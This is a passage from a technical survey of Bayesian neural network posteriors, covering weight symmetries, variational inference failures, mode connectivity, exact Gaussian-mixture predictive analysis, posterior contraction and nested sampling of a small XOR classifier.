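With two hidden units, the two peaks are no longer separated. If u₁ = v₁ = cos θ and u₂ = v₂ = sin θ, then for every angle θ the slope is cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 and the squared weights add up to 2. As θ goes from 0 to 180 degrees, the weights move along a circle from one peak, where u₁ = v₁ = 1, to the other, where u₁ = v₁ = −1, and the fit and the prior density stay constant.

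ReLU networks lack this rotation, but one spare unit is enough to exchange two others without changing the function. Suppose units A and B are in use and C is idle. A's contribution can be split between A and C and shifted gradually until C carries all of it. B's contribution can then move to A in the same way, and finally C's to B. The fit and the weight penalty stay constant throughout. But each step passes through a point where a unit's share is zero, and sampling chains almost never reach such points. Two connected regions can therefore still be separate for any sampler that runs for a realistic time.

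In Kobialka and colleagues' experiments, chains in small networks stayed at distinct modes, while in larger networks the distributions of individual weights became connected and resembled the prior. In networks with four hidden layers, the weight distributions in the middle layers were close to their Gaussian prior, but those in the first and last layers often had several peaks or very narrow ranges. The largest experiments used 10 million samples from 10,000 chains.

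Smooth plots of one or two weights are limited evidence that the whole posterior is connected. Pooling chains from many permuted copies mixes the weights of all hidden units, so many narrow peaks at different positions can add up to one broad peak. The effect of extra chains on test predictions is more informative. For both a fully connected network and a convolutional one, the probability assigned to test data improved with the first few chains but stopped improving after about 10 to 20, so a single chain was not enough.

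The wider networks did not converge on one function either. The variance among the sampled functions increased as the weight distributions became connected. Kobialka and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether the smoother posterior lets the sampler find more of the true variety or whether larger networks have more freedom.

### Symmetries can still harm variational inference

The other copies do not affect a Laplace approximation, but copies that are close together can distort the Gaussian that variational inference fits.

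Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* with the two-weight network f(x) = ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x), trained on the function α|x|. The posterior has equivalent modes at (α, −α) and (−α, α). For small α, the fitted Gaussian was centred between them, near (0, 0), where the network outputs zero for every input. Here the approximation can be too wide, whereas one that misses a mode is usually too narrow.

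Gelberg and colleagues propose optimizing a mixture of all the permuted copies of the Gaussian. This removes the incentive to cover several copies at once, and the predictions can still come from one Gaussian. At α = 0.2, the average test error fell from 0.18 to 0.12, but the standard deviations across runs, 0.19 and 0.16, were larger than the difference. On MNIST, the gain was more consistent but small. Accuracy rose from 95.43 to 95.55 percent with 30 hidden units, and by less with narrower networks. They also prove that, in a wide network with one hidden layer, the nearest equivalent copy is close relative to the overall size of the weights, which suggests width makes the problem worse.

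Continuous symmetries can have a much larger effect. In *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022) studied a linear model whose output is the average of K weights. Raising one weight and lowering another by the same amount leaves the output unchanged, so the weights are strongly correlated in the exact posterior. Mean-field variational inference cannot represent these correlations because it treats the weights as independent.

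With ten observations, and with both the noise and the prior for the average having variance 1, the exact posterior variance of the average is 1/11, or about 0.09, for any number of weights K. The mean-field variance is 1/(1 + 10/K), which is 0.5 for 10 weights and 0.99 for 1,000, almost as if there were no data. Kurle and colleagues attribute this to an extra penalty in the evidence lower bound, equal to the divergence between the mean-field distribution and a version of it that includes the symmetry. The penalty disappears if the approximation reverts to the prior. Under their conditions, the two distributions make the same predictions when they have the same parameters, so the harm comes from optimization, which arrives at different parameters.

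### Are independently trained networks separate peaks?

If every pair of trained networks were connected by weights that fit equally well, it would be misleading to describe them as separate peaks. The usual way to check is to follow a path from one network to the other. Let L(t) be the loss on the straight line between them, with t = 0 at the first network and t = 1 at the second. The loss barrier is

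B = max over t of { L(t) − [(1 − t) L(0) + t L(1)] }

The barrier is the largest rise in loss along a path above the interpolated losses of its endpoints. In the one-weight model, the loss is 50(1 − w²)², which is zero at w = −1 and w = 1 and 50 nats at w = 0. With only one weight, every continuous path between these endpoints passes through w = 0, so the 50-nat barrier is unavoidable.

Two networks can compute the same function even if there is a barrier on the straight line between them. For example, the modes (α, −α) and (−α, α) of Gelberg and colleagues' network are equivalent, but there is a barrier between them because their midpoint is (0, 0). A curved path of low loss may still connect networks separated by such a barrier. In 2018 Garipov and colleagues and, separately, Draxler and colleagues found curved paths of this kind between independently trained networks, as Ryum and Kang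 (2026) recount in *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*.

Later work tried to straighten these paths. Entezari and colleagues (2022) and Ainsworth and colleagues (2023) showed that much of the barrier disappears in sufficiently wide networks if the hidden units are first matched. One way to do this is to measure the similarity between every unit of one network and every unit of the other, then renumber the second network's units to maximize the total similarity of the matched pairs. Without this step, averaging the weights mixes units with unrelated roles. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) states the general hypothesis that low-loss points are linearly connected once permutations are taken into account.

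If the hypothesis holds, many posterior modes that appear separate lie in the same low-loss region once their hidden units are reordered. But predictions can still change along a path where the loss stays low, especially at inputs unlike those used to measure the loss.

### Connected mean networks, disconnected Bayesian averages

Ito and colleagues (2026) reported that enough width can remove the barrier even without matching the units. Averaging the weights of two wide networks shrinks the outputs, so their result requires dividing the outputs by a calibrated temperature before the softmax. Ryum and Kang asked whether the same holds for Bayesian predictions. Rossi and colleagues (2023) had found that the barrier for Bayesian averages fell with width only after matching, but had not separately tested the networks at the centers of the distributions.

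They trained ResNet20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 at 1, 8, 16 and 32 times its standard width. For each width, they fitted six mean-field Gaussian posteriors from different random starts and grouped them into three pairs. They interpolated both the means and the standard deviations of the weights between the two posteriors in each pair, without matching units. At 25 points on each path, they evaluated the mean network, whose weights are the Gaussian means, and the Bayesian average over 128 sampled networks. They fitted a separate temperature for each predictor at each point, using 2,000 test images, and measured the barrier on the other 8,000.

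At standard width, the mean network and the Bayesian average both had large barriers. Greater width lowered the mean network's barrier, but the Bayesian average's barrier remained large. At 32 times the standard width, the two predictors were almost equally accurate at the ends of the path, but at the midpoint the Bayesian average lost most of the accuracy that the mean network kept. The predictors differ only in the random variation of the weights, so that variation must reduce accuracy more in the middle than at the ends.

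The cause is a loss of signal in each layer. Consider an idealized case in which each network's weights respond only to that network's own hidden activity, and the two networks' activities are orthogonal. At the midpoint, the input to a layer contains the activities of both networks, and the weight matrix is the average of the two matrices:

½(M_a + M_b)(h_a + h_b) = ½(M_a h_a + M_b h_b)

The cross terms M_a h_b and M_b h_a are zero. If the vectors h_a, h_b, M_a h_a and M_b h_b all have length 1, the squared length of the input is 2 and that of the output is ½. The ratio of output to input is therefore ¼, compared with 1 at either end of the path. The standard deviations of the weights are about the same all along the path, so the noise per unit of input does not fall. The squared noise is therefore four times as large relative to the squared signal as it is at either end.

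The trained networks came close to this case as their width increased:

| Width | Relative squared noise, midpoint vs. ends | Part of the gain loss from applying each network's weights to the mixed input |
|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 2.75 | 1.44 |
| ×8 | 3.72 | 1.86 |
| ×16 | 3.94 | 1.95 |
| ×32 | 3.81 | 1.91 |

All values are medians over the hidden layers and the three pairs. Averaging the two outputs contributes another factor of about 2 at every width. As the networks become wider, the factor in the last column approaches 2 and their means become connected. Widening the networks therefore lowers one barrier and keeps the other high.

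Ryum and Kang's remedy is to shrink the standard deviations along the path by the factor

c(t) = 1 − 2t(1 − t)

This equals 1 at both ends and ½ in the middle, where it divides the squared noise by four. They prove that, under idealized conditions, the relative noise then never exceeds its value at the ends. In the experiments, the rescaling removed most of the Bayesian average's calibrated barrier, but the remainder was still higher than the mean network's barrier. Without temperature calibration, the barrier fell less, from 1.66 to 0.90 nats at 16 times the standard width and from 1.59 to 0.72 nats at 32 times.

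If this explanation is right, doubling the standard deviations at the ends of the path should reduce accuracy there as much as the original noise does at the midpoint. The losses were similar in networks 32 times the standard width, but at 16 times the midpoint still lost about 15 percentage points more, so noise within individual layers cannot fully explain the loss. The gap between the two predictors also appeared in networks with batch normalization, which rescales the activity in each layer, even though Ryum and Kang recomputed the normalization for every sampled network.

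The result applies to mean-field approximations and does not establish a barrier in the exact posterior. The fitted standard deviations varied little within a layer. In two control runs they were almost identical to those produced by the prior term of the objective alone, so the data had hardly influenced them. A posterior with more varied widths might behave differently. But the experiment does show that a low-loss path between the centers of two Gaussians does not guarantee that a Gaussian of the same width will work when centered partway along that path.

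### One valley, many functions

Even if all good weight settings belong to a single connected valley, a Gaussian at one point can miss most of the uncertainty. Adding a second weight to the one-weight model gives an example:

f(x; w, v) = w² + v² + wx

The training example is again x = 0, y = 1, and the noise standard deviation is 0.1. The fit is perfect everywhere on the circle w² + v² = 1. The straight path from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) still has a barrier of 50 nats, but a path along the circle has none. With equal Gaussian priors on both weights, the posterior is a ring of constant height with no separate peaks.

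At x = 1 the networks on this ring output 1 + w, which ranges from 0 to 2. Every point on the circle is equally probable, so the outputs have a mean of 1 and a variance of about 0.5. They are most concentrated near 0 and 2, because w changes slowly along the circle near the ends of its range. The predictive distribution therefore has two peaks, even though the posterior has no separate modes.

A Laplace approximation at (1, 0) treats a short stretch of the ring as straight. The loss has no curvature in the direction of v, so only the weight penalty limits the variance there. But the derivative of the output with respect to v is also zero at this point, so linearized Laplace gets no predictive variance from that direction. Its only predictive variance is the 0.0225 from w, as in the one-weight model, which is less than 5 percent of the total.

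The circle of the two-unit linear network looks much the same in weight space, and a Gaussian describes it just as badly. But all its points compute the same function, so accurately describing any small part of it would be enough for prediction.

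## How equal training error can lead to separate predictions

Two networks can agree on every training example and still disagree at a new input, because the data constrain the hidden units only at the training inputs. Measuring how much uncertainty this adds requires the full predictive distribution. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, made this distribution computable by using a prior that allows only a finite list of settings for the hidden weights and remains Gaussian on the output weights. The predictive distribution is then exactly a mixture of Gaussians, with one component for each setting.

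### An exact Gaussian mixture

Write Θ for all the weights below the output layer, w for the p output weights, and h(x) for the outputs of the p units in the last hidden layer. The network computes

f(x; w, Θ) = wᵀh(x)

The prior on each output weight is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/p. The prior on Θ allows J candidates, Θ₁ to Θ_J, with probabilities ρ₁ to ρ_J.

For any one candidate, the hidden outputs are known numbers and the network is linear in w, so Bayesian linear regression gives the exact answer. Let Kⱼ be the n × n matrix with entries hⱼ(xᵢ)ᵀhⱼ(xₗ)/p, which measure how similarly candidate j's hidden layer responds to two training inputs. Let kⱼ(x) be the vector of the same similarities between a new input x and each training input. With targets y and noise variance σ², candidate j predicts a Gaussian with

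mean mⱼ(x) = kⱼ(x)ᵀ (Kⱼ + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance vⱼ(x) = σ² + hⱼ(x)ᵀhⱼ(x)/p − kⱼ(x)ᵀ (Kⱼ + σ²I)⁻¹ kⱼ(x)

The weight of each component follows from Bayes' rule:

πⱼ = ρⱼLⱼ / (ρ₁L₁ + … + ρ_J L_J)

where Lⱼ is the candidate's marginal likelihood, averaged over the prior on w:

log Lⱼ = −½ yᵀ(Kⱼ + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log |Kⱼ + σ²I| − (n/2) log 2π

The full predictive distribution is the sum of these Gaussians, each multiplied by its weight πⱼ.

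The marginal likelihood and the fitted values at the training inputs, Kⱼ(Kⱼ + σ²I)⁻¹y, depend on the hidden weights only through Kⱼ. Two candidates with the same K therefore fit the training data identically, and if their prior probabilities are equal, they get equal posterior weight. Their predictions at a new input x can still differ, because those also depend on kⱼ(x), which K does not determine.

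Fisher and Marzouk extend the method to classification, where the predicted class probabilities are a weighted average over the candidates. The integral over w no longer has a closed form, so each candidate's contribution is approximate.

### A one-unit network worked by hand

The smallest example has two inputs and one ReLU unit:

f(x; w, θ) = w ReLU(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂)

The only training example is x = (1, 1) with target 1. The noise variance is 0.01 and the prior variance of w is 1. The hidden weights θ are either (1, 0) or (0, 1), with equal prior probability, so the unit responds to only one of the two inputs.

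The unit outputs 1 at the training input for both candidates, so K is the single number 1. Both candidates therefore have the same marginal likelihood, the density at 1 of a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1.01, and each still has a weight of one half. The posterior of w is also the same for both, with mean 1/1.01 ≈ 0.99 and variance 0.01/1.01 ≈ 0.0099.

At the new input (1, 0), the unit with weights (1, 0) still outputs 1, so its network predicts 0.99. The variance of this prediction is 0.0099 + 0.01 = 0.0199, which gives a standard deviation of 0.14. The unit with weights (0, 1) outputs 0, so its network predicts 0 whatever the value of w. The standard deviation of that prediction is 0.10, which comes only from the noise.

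The mixture has a mean of 0.495. The within-mode variance is the average of 0.0199 and 0.01, or about 0.015, and the between-mode variance is ¼ × 0.99² ≈ 0.245. The total is 0.26, which gives a standard deviation of 0.51. That is 3.6 times the standard deviation of one candidate and 5.1 times that of the other. The means are far enough apart that the mixture has two clear peaks with almost no probability between them.

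The two settings compute different functions, so this disagreement does not come from a symmetry of the network. The settings differ by the vector (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the training input (1, 1). Moving the hidden weights in that direction therefore cannot change the unit's response to the training example, but it does change the response to almost any other input.

### Filling the gap with continuous hidden weights

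A real network's hidden weights vary continuously, and settings between (1, 0) and (0, 1) might fill the gap between the two peaks. The simplest way to test this is to allow every point on the line between them, θ = (v, 1 − v), with v uniform between 0 and 1. The unit outputs 1 at the training input for every v, so all these settings have the same marginal likelihood and the posterior of v stays uniform. At the input (1, 0), the network predicts 0.99v, so the predictive distribution is flat from 0 to 0.99, with edges blurred by noise. The gap has disappeared, but the standard deviation is still 0.31, more than twice that of any single setting on the line.

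A more usual prior gives θ₁, θ₂ and w independent standard Gaussians. To fit the training example, w(θ₁ + θ₂) must be close to 1, so the output at (1, 0) is approximately

max(0, θ₁ / (θ₁ + θ₂))

For any given sum θ₁ + θ₂, the ratio in this formula has a Gaussian distribution centered on ½. Its width depends on the sum. Averaging numerically over the posterior of the sum gives three groups of outputs:

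- About 20 percent of the posterior has a negative θ₁. The unit is silent at (1, 0) and the output is 0.
- About 60 percent has two positive hidden weights and an output between 0 and 1.
- About 20 percent has a negative θ₂ and an output above 1.

With the noise added, the predictive distribution has one peak near 0 and another near 0.5, and the old peak at 0.99 is gone. The gap between the two peaks has nearly filled, with its lowest point only about 10 percent below the second peak, even though the total standard deviation has risen to about 0.60.

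| Allowed hidden weights | Predictive distribution at (1, 0) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) only | One peak at 0.99 | 0.14 |
| (0, 1) only | One peak at 0 | 0.10 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | Two separate peaks | 0.51 |
| The line between them | Flat from 0 to 0.99 | 0.31 |
| All, with a Gaussian prior | Peaks near 0 and 0.5, shallow valley | 0.60 |

Even the remaining peak near 0 arises largely because the network has only one hidden unit, so the whole network is silent whenever that unit is. Kobialka and colleagues point out that if the first-layer weights of a network with M hidden units are symmetric around zero, all M units are silent at a given input with probability 2⁻ᴹ. With ten units, this probability is below 0.1 percent.

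The example suggests treating the number of peaks and the variance as separate questions. Making the hidden weights continuous produced either one peak or two, depending on the prior, but the total variance was always larger than with fixed hidden weights.

### 200,000 random candidates

In their first experiment, Fisher and Marzouk imitated a Gaussian prior by drawing 200,000 candidates at random and giving each the same prior probability. The networks had one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases. Each candidate's hidden weights were independent Gaussians, scaled to give each hidden unit's output a variance of about 1. The inputs were standard Gaussian vectors of dimension d = 10, 100 or 1,000, and the noise variance was 0.01. The number of training examples n and the number of hidden units p each ranged from half of d to twice d.

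For each combination, they counted the components with a weight above 10⁻⁶. With d = 10, up to 98 percent of the candidates passed this threshold at several sizes. With larger d and n close to p, often only one candidate passed, and the predictive distribution then had a single peak. Away from n = p, the plotted predictive distributions at individual test inputs often had several clear peaks.

Fisher and Marzouk explain the pattern by how well the output layer can compensate for random hidden weights. When p is much larger than n, the output weights can fit the targets with almost any hidden layer, so many candidates do well. When n is much larger than p, no candidate fits well, and many are about equally poor. Near n = p, a few candidates fit much better than the rest. The spread of the log marginal likelihood per training example peaked there, and lower noise made the peak more pronounced.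 They connect this peak with double descent, in which test error tends to rise when there are just enough parameters to fit the data and fall again as more are added.

Component weights depend on the total difference in log marginal likelihood, so small differences per example matter more as the training set grows. With 1,000 examples, a difference of 0.01 nats per example adds up to 10 nats, which gives the candidate with the higher likelihood about 22,000 times the weight. This helps explain why the region with few significant components expanded as the networks and training sets grew.

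A lone surviving component is weak evidence that the true posterior has one dominant mode. With d = p = 1,000, each candidate has a million hidden weights, and 200,000 random draws cover a negligible part of that space. The surviving component is only the best of those draws, and a longer list would probably contain a better one with different predictions. Fisher and Marzouk acknowledge that covering the space adequately should take more candidates as n increases. The patterns in the counts were similar with lists of 20, 2,000 and 200,000 candidates, but the predictive variance could change with the length of the list.

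The counts also give little information about the number of peaks. On a list of 200,000 equally probable candidates, the average weight is 5 × 10⁻⁶, and a component needs only a fifth of that, 10⁻⁶, to pass the threshold. If one component had 90 percent of the weight and 50,000 others shared the remaining 10 percent equally, the count would be 50,001.

A component also need not produce its own peak. *On Mixtures of Three Homoscedastic Gaussian Densities* (2026) restates that, for predictions of a single number, a mixture of k Gaussians has at most k peaks, even if their variances differ. It can have far fewer. *Introduction to finite mixtures* (2017) gives an example with five components spaced 2.5 standard deviations apart. With weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, they form only three peaks, and 1,000 draws from the mixture look like a single cluster. Even 196,000 components can add up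 to one smooth peak if they have similar weights and their means follow a bell curve. A mixture with many components may therefore have fewer peaks than a mixture with only a few.

The plotted predictive distributions are the direct evidence that separate peaks occur under this prior. They cover only two or three test inputs for each network size shown, so they do not give the fraction of inputs or datasets for which this happens.

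### 1,000 candidates built to fit equally well

Random draws may miss the hidden weights that fit best, so in a second experiment Fisher and Marzouk constructed candidates with high marginal likelihood. They started by asking which matrix K maximizes it. If any K were possible, the answer would be

K* = (1 − σ²/‖y‖²) yyᵀ

The factor in parentheses is close to 1. The entries of yyᵀ are products of pairs of targets, so the best hidden layer responds similarly to inputs with similar targets. For example, targets of 2, 1 and −1 give

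| | Target 2 | Target 1 | Target −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target 2 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Target 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Target −1 | −2 | −1 | 1 |

ReLU units cannot produce the negative entries, because their outputs are never negative. Fisher and Marzouk conjecture that replacing the negative entries with zero gives approximately the best achievable K. In the example, some units would respond to the first two inputs in a ratio of 2 to 1, and others only to the third.

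A test of the conjecture compared the constructed hidden layer with the best of the 200,000 random candidates. When n was at most d, the constructed layer had at least as high a marginal likelihood, and its advantage was largest for large d and n = p. When n exceeded d, its marginal likelihood was considerably lower. The construction can fail in that case because each hidden unit has only d weights to produce n prescribed responses.

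Many hidden layers share this K. Fisher and Marzouk varied them in three ways:

- **Rotation.** Multiplying the vector of hidden outputs by a rotation matrix leaves every entry of K unchanged. They used only rotations that keep the outputs nonnegative.
- **Preimage sampling.** If a ReLU unit must be silent on a training example, its input there can be any negative number.
- **Column-space sampling.** If n is smaller than d, the training inputs span only n directions. Changing a hidden unit's weights in the other d − n directions has no effect on its training responses, as with the direction (1, −1) in the one-unit network.

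Ten choices of each gave 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 candidates with identical marginal likelihoods. If their prior probabilities are also equal, each candidate has a weight of 1/1,000 for any training set.

The candidates often made clearly different predictions. With 70 training examples, 170 hidden units and 100 input dimensions, the predictive distribution had several peaks. Most of the plotted examples with n = p also had several peaks, although random candidates had usually produced only one there. Fisher and Marzouk conclude that the single peak near n = p in the first experiment was an artifact of drawing hidden weights independently. When they varied one construction at a time, rotation and column-space sampling produced more distinct peaks than preimage sampling.

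This is good evidence that networks with equal training error can make separate predictions for reasons other than permutation or rescaling symmetries. It is much weaker evidence about how a posterior distributes its probability, because the list of candidates depends on the training targets, and a prior in the strict sense must not depend on them. With an ordinary continuous prior, hidden weights that fit slightly worse could occupy so much more volume that they outweigh all the constructed ones.

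Fisher and Marzouk partly address this concern by comparing the constructed weights with draws from the Gaussian prior. The two distributions were close, with the constructed weights only slightly more spread out, so the individual values are plausible under an ordinary prior. But the comparison ignores correlations between weights. If a network requires specific relationships between its weights, such networks can have negligible prior probability even when each weight looks ordinary.

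The gaps between the peaks also depend on the short list. No unit in the constructed hidden layer responds both to examples with positive targets and to examples with negative ones. Units in the same group can gradually transfer their share of the response to one another, and if there are more than two units, a unit can fade to zero in one group and then join the other. These changes leave K constant. If n is at most d and the training inputs are linearly independent, any two candidates are therefore connected by a continuous path of equal marginal likelihood, and the mean prediction takes every value between theirs along it. A continuous prior would put some probability in the gaps, though possibly very little.

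### Why the variance did not shrink

Fisher and Marzouk also used the constructed candidates to test for contraction, the narrowing of the predictive distribution around the true value as the training set grows. They increased n, d and p together, holding n/d at 0.7 and keeping p/n fixed. For each result, they took the median variance over ten test inputs for each set of targets, then averaged the medians over ten sets. The predictive variance increased with the size of the problem, and it also rose faster with p/n in larger problems.

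The number of weights helps explain this. The network has p(d + 1) weights, so with n = p it has d + 1 weights per training example. Raising d from 100 to 300 raises this ratio from 101 to 301, so the data determine a smaller fraction of the network even though the training set grows in proportion to the width.

A posterior can fail to contract even if it has only one mode. Suppose a linear model f(x) = wᵀx has d weights with a prior variance of 1/d each, and n noiseless training examples with standard Gaussian inputs. If n is smaller than d, the data determine w in n directions and leave the prior variance of 1/d in the other d − n. A new Gaussian input has an expected squared length of d − n in those directions, so the average predictive variance is (d − n)/d. If n and d grow together with n/d fixed at 0.7, this variance stays at 0.3, although the posterior is a single Gaussian. Non-contraction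 therefore indicates that the data are insufficient, but not whether the remaining uncertainty lies within one mode or between several.

Results on Bayes-optimal prediction support the same conclusion. Camilli, Tieplova and colleagues (2025), in *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models*, studied deep networks trained on data from a random network of the same architecture. They proved that when the training set, the input dimension and all the widths grow in proportion, the lowest achievable prediction error approaches that of a generalized linear model, which passes a linear function of the input through a fixed output function and adds noise. In this limit, the hidden layers' nonlinear structure acts as extra noise. The result also holds for somewhat larger training sets, if the number of training examples grows more slowly than the smallest layer size to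 the power 1.5. It assumes smooth, odd activation functions such as tanh, so it does not cover the ReLU networks of Fisher and Marzouk.

When a network's width is proportional to the input dimension d, its number of weights grows with d². *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (2024) gives this as the intuition for why a number of examples proportional to d is too small to learn more than a linear approximation. The paper also analyzes training sets that grow with d², for networks whose hidden units square their inputs.

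If the input dimension stays fixed, the prospects are better. Nguyen, Westerhout and Arbel (2026), in *Sieve-free ReLU Bayesian priors with near-minimax posterior contraction*, proved contraction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a prior that does not change with the amount of data. The prior covers networks of every finite width. The proof concerns a fractional posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1 and so gives the data less influence than Bayes' rule does. For target functions that satisfy a Lipschitz condition, meaning that the output changes at most in proportion to the distance between inputs, the squared prediction error falls at the rate

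(log n / n)^(2/(2 + d))

after limiting the sampled functions to a bounded range. Apart from the logarithm, no method can guarantee a faster rate for all such functions.

This rate is extremely slow in high dimensions. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the squared error requires about 2.8 times as much data with one input dimension, 64 times as much with ten, and about 2 × 10¹⁵ times as much with 100. The posterior can therefore contract in the limit but still be very uncertain at any realistic sample size, at least for functions with no structure beyond this smoothness.

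Experiments with fixed networks usually find that uncertainty falls as the training set grows. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, trained image classifiers on increasing fractions of standard datasets and measured model uncertainty with dropout, deep ensembles and partial MCMC. Uncertainty mostly fell as a power of the number of training examples, but it rose when they combined dropout with a training method that favors flat minima, and it stayed flat when they fine-tuned a pretrained language model.

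These measurements are of the approximations, which may contract even when the posterior does not. Rosso and colleagues confirm that the variance of linearized Laplace declines at a rate approaching 1/n. In the one-weight model with two modes, it declines at this rate while the variance between the modes stays constant.

The results may also depend on the synthetic targets. Fisher and Marzouk say only that the targets are centered with unit variance and do not name a function that produced them. If the targets were unrelated to the inputs, there would be nothing to learn, and a failure to contract would be unsurprising. If they came from a simple function, the hidden weights that fit well might agree more often at new inputs. The mixture formulas work for any targets, so repeating the experiments with known functions and real datasets would show how much the targets matter.

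### Are single-mode approximations overconfident?

Fisher and Marzouk conclude that several posterior modes contribute to the predictive uncertainty. They consider two ways a longer or better list of candidates could change the predictive distribution. One component might come to dominate, or new components might fill the gaps until the distribution had a single peak. In the second case, they argue, an approximation based on one good candidate would still underestimate the uncertainty.

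The reply is correct for an approximation that fixes the hidden weights. In the one-unit network, filling in the line between the two candidates removed the gap but left a standard deviation of 0.31, compared with 0.10 to 0.14 for any single candidate. The reply does not cover the case where one component dominates and a single candidate would be enough. The constructed candidates make that case less likely by showing that equally good alternatives exist, but they do not rule it out.

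Whether the conclusion extends to other single-mode approximations depends on which weights they treat as uncertain. Each component of Fisher and Marzouk's mixture fixes all the hidden weights and averages only over the output weights. In regression, a last-layer Laplace approximation does the same with the hidden weights that training found, so the experiments are direct evidence about last-layer methods. A Laplace approximation over all the weights also lets the hidden weights vary, so it can be much wider than one component.

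With Gaussian priors on all three weights, the one-unit network's posterior has a single peak, at w ≈ 0.84 and θ₁ = θ₂ ≈ 0.59, where the network predicts 0.50 for the input (1, 0). Fixing the hidden weights at the peak gives a standard deviation of about 0.11 for this prediction. Full linearized Laplace instead keeps the prior variance along the direction (1, −1) in the hidden weights, because that direction is flat. This gives a predictive standard deviation of 0.60, which matches the exact posterior's to two decimal places.

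The agreement is this close partly because two errors happen to cancel. Linearized Laplace overestimates the variance by leaving out ReLU's cutoff of negative outputs, and it underestimates the spread for settings with a small θ₁ + θ₂. The shape of its predictive distribution is still wrong, with about 20 percent of the probability on negative network outputs, where the exact posterior has almost none. But it does recover, from a single mode, the uncertainty that a fixed hidden layer misses.

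Larger networks have many such directions. *Bayes without Underfitting* (Miani, Roy and Hauberg, 2024) builds a Gaussian around a trained network that varies only in directions that leave the linearized training predictions unchanged. The paper proves that the Gaussian's linearized predictive variance is zero at every training input. At a new input, the variance is positive if the derivatives of the output there are not a linear combination of the derivatives at the training inputs. A single Gaussian can therefore represent disagreement between networks with equal training error, provided they lie in a flat direction from the trained network.

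Column-space changes are the clearest case because they leave the real network's training responses unchanged at any distance. But at a new input, a large enough change can switch a unit on or off, which the linear approximation misses. Rotations usually change the hidden and output weights together along a curved path, which a Gaussian can follow only for a short distance. A full Laplace approximation should therefore recover only part of the variance between Fisher and Marzouk's candidates. Their experiments do not measure how much, because they compare the mixture with its own components and include no Laplace approximation over all the weights.

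"Overconfident" also has two meanings. In these experiments, it means narrower than the exact predictive distribution under the chosen prior. In practice, an approximation is overconfident if its intervals contain the true outcomes less often than they should. An approximation can be overconfident in the first sense and still be well calibrated in practice if the exact distribution is too wide. Fisher and Marzouk suggest that the full Bayesian predictive distribution of an overparameterized network may be poorly calibrated, citing work by Immer and colleagues in which linearized Laplace gave better predictions than more diffuse alternatives. They leave the effect of predictive uncertainty on test error to future work.

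## What near-exact sampling of the posterior shows

Fisher and Marzouk decided in advance which hidden weights their posterior could contain. With an ordinary continuous prior, we have to sample the posterior to learn how its probability is divided among modes. For a very small network, we can do this almost exactly.

### Fourteen modes in a nine-parameter network

In *Split personalities in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Yallup, Handley and colleagues (2022) sampled the posterior of a nine-parameter classifier with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The task was exclusive or (XOR) with enough noise for the classes to overlap. In the training set, class 1 had 30 points around (1, 1) and 100 around (−1, −1), and class 0 had 10 points around (1, −1) and 80 around (−1, 1).

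Even without noise, a network of this size can solve XOR in two ways. Each hidden unit switches on at a line, so two units with parallel lines can mark out a band. One solution assigns class 1 to the band between the lines x₁ − x₂ = −1 and x₁ − x₂ = 1. The other assigns class 0 to the band between x₁ + x₂ = −1 and x₁ + x₂ = 1. Both classify all four centers correctly, but at (0, 0) the first predicts class 1 and the second predicts class 0, and at (3, 0) the predictions are swapped. We therefore have reason to expect modes that compute different functions.

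Yallup and colleagues used nested sampling, a method for computing the marginal likelihood that also produces posterior samples. It works as follows:

1. Draw N "live points" from the prior.
2. Remove the live point with the lowest likelihood and record it.
3. Replace it with a new draw from the prior, accepting only points with a higher likelihood than the one just removed.
4. Repeat until the remaining region can add almost nothing to the total.

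Each replacement shrinks the remaining share of the prior, X, by a factor of about e^(−1/N). The marginal likelihood is then approximately

p(D) ≈ Σᵢ Lᵢ (Xᵢ₋₁ − Xᵢ)

where Lᵢ is the likelihood of the i-th removed point. Dividing a point's term by the total gives its posterior weight. With the 1,000 live points that Yallup and colleagues used, about 6,900 replacements shrink the region to a thousandth of the prior.

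As the likelihood threshold rises, the permitted region splits into islands around the modes. The software, PolyChord, tracks these islands and adds up the terms for each one separately, which gives each mode's marginal likelihood and hence its mode weight. The sampler never has to cross from one mode to another, because the live points were spread over the whole prior before the islands separated. It can still miss a mode, because an island that holds less than about a thousandth of the remaining volume when it separates will often contain no live point.

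With a uniform prior from −5 to 5 on every parameter, Yallup and colleagues found 14 modes with at least a thousandth of the largest mode's marginal likelihood. A second prior, designed to exclude equivalent copies of the same mode, left two modes. If the two hidden units have incoming weights (a, b) and (c, d), this prior requires a and d to be positive, 4ad to exceed (b + c)², and b − c to have a fixed sign.

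This condition excludes some functions altogether, as well as duplicate copies, so the drop from 14 modes to two does not show exactly how many were copies. For example, with incoming weights (1, 0.1) and (1, 0.2), none of the eight equivalent copies satisfies the condition. However, both priors led to the same average predictions, which suggests that little was lost. The two remaining modes made different predictions, so symmetry does not account for all the modes even in this tiny network.

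### How the mode weights shape the decision boundary

If p₁(x) and p₂(x) are the probabilities of class 1 averaged within each mode, the full prediction is

p(x) = π₁ p₁(x) + π₂ p₂(x)

where π₁ and π₂ are the mode weights from nested sampling. The decision boundary is the set of points where p(x) = ½.

Suppose the two modes have weights 0.7 and 0.3. At a point where the larger mode gives class 1 a probability of 0.6 and the smaller mode gives it 0.1, the full prediction is 0.45, so the predicted class differs from the larger mode's. Where the larger mode gives 0.9, the smaller mode cannot change the class, because the full prediction is at least 0.63. The combined boundary therefore stays close to the larger mode's boundary where that mode is confident and shifts where it is not. Yallup and colleagues point out that no single setting of the nine parameters can produce the boundary they obtained.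 An average of even two such networks uses four hidden units instead of two.

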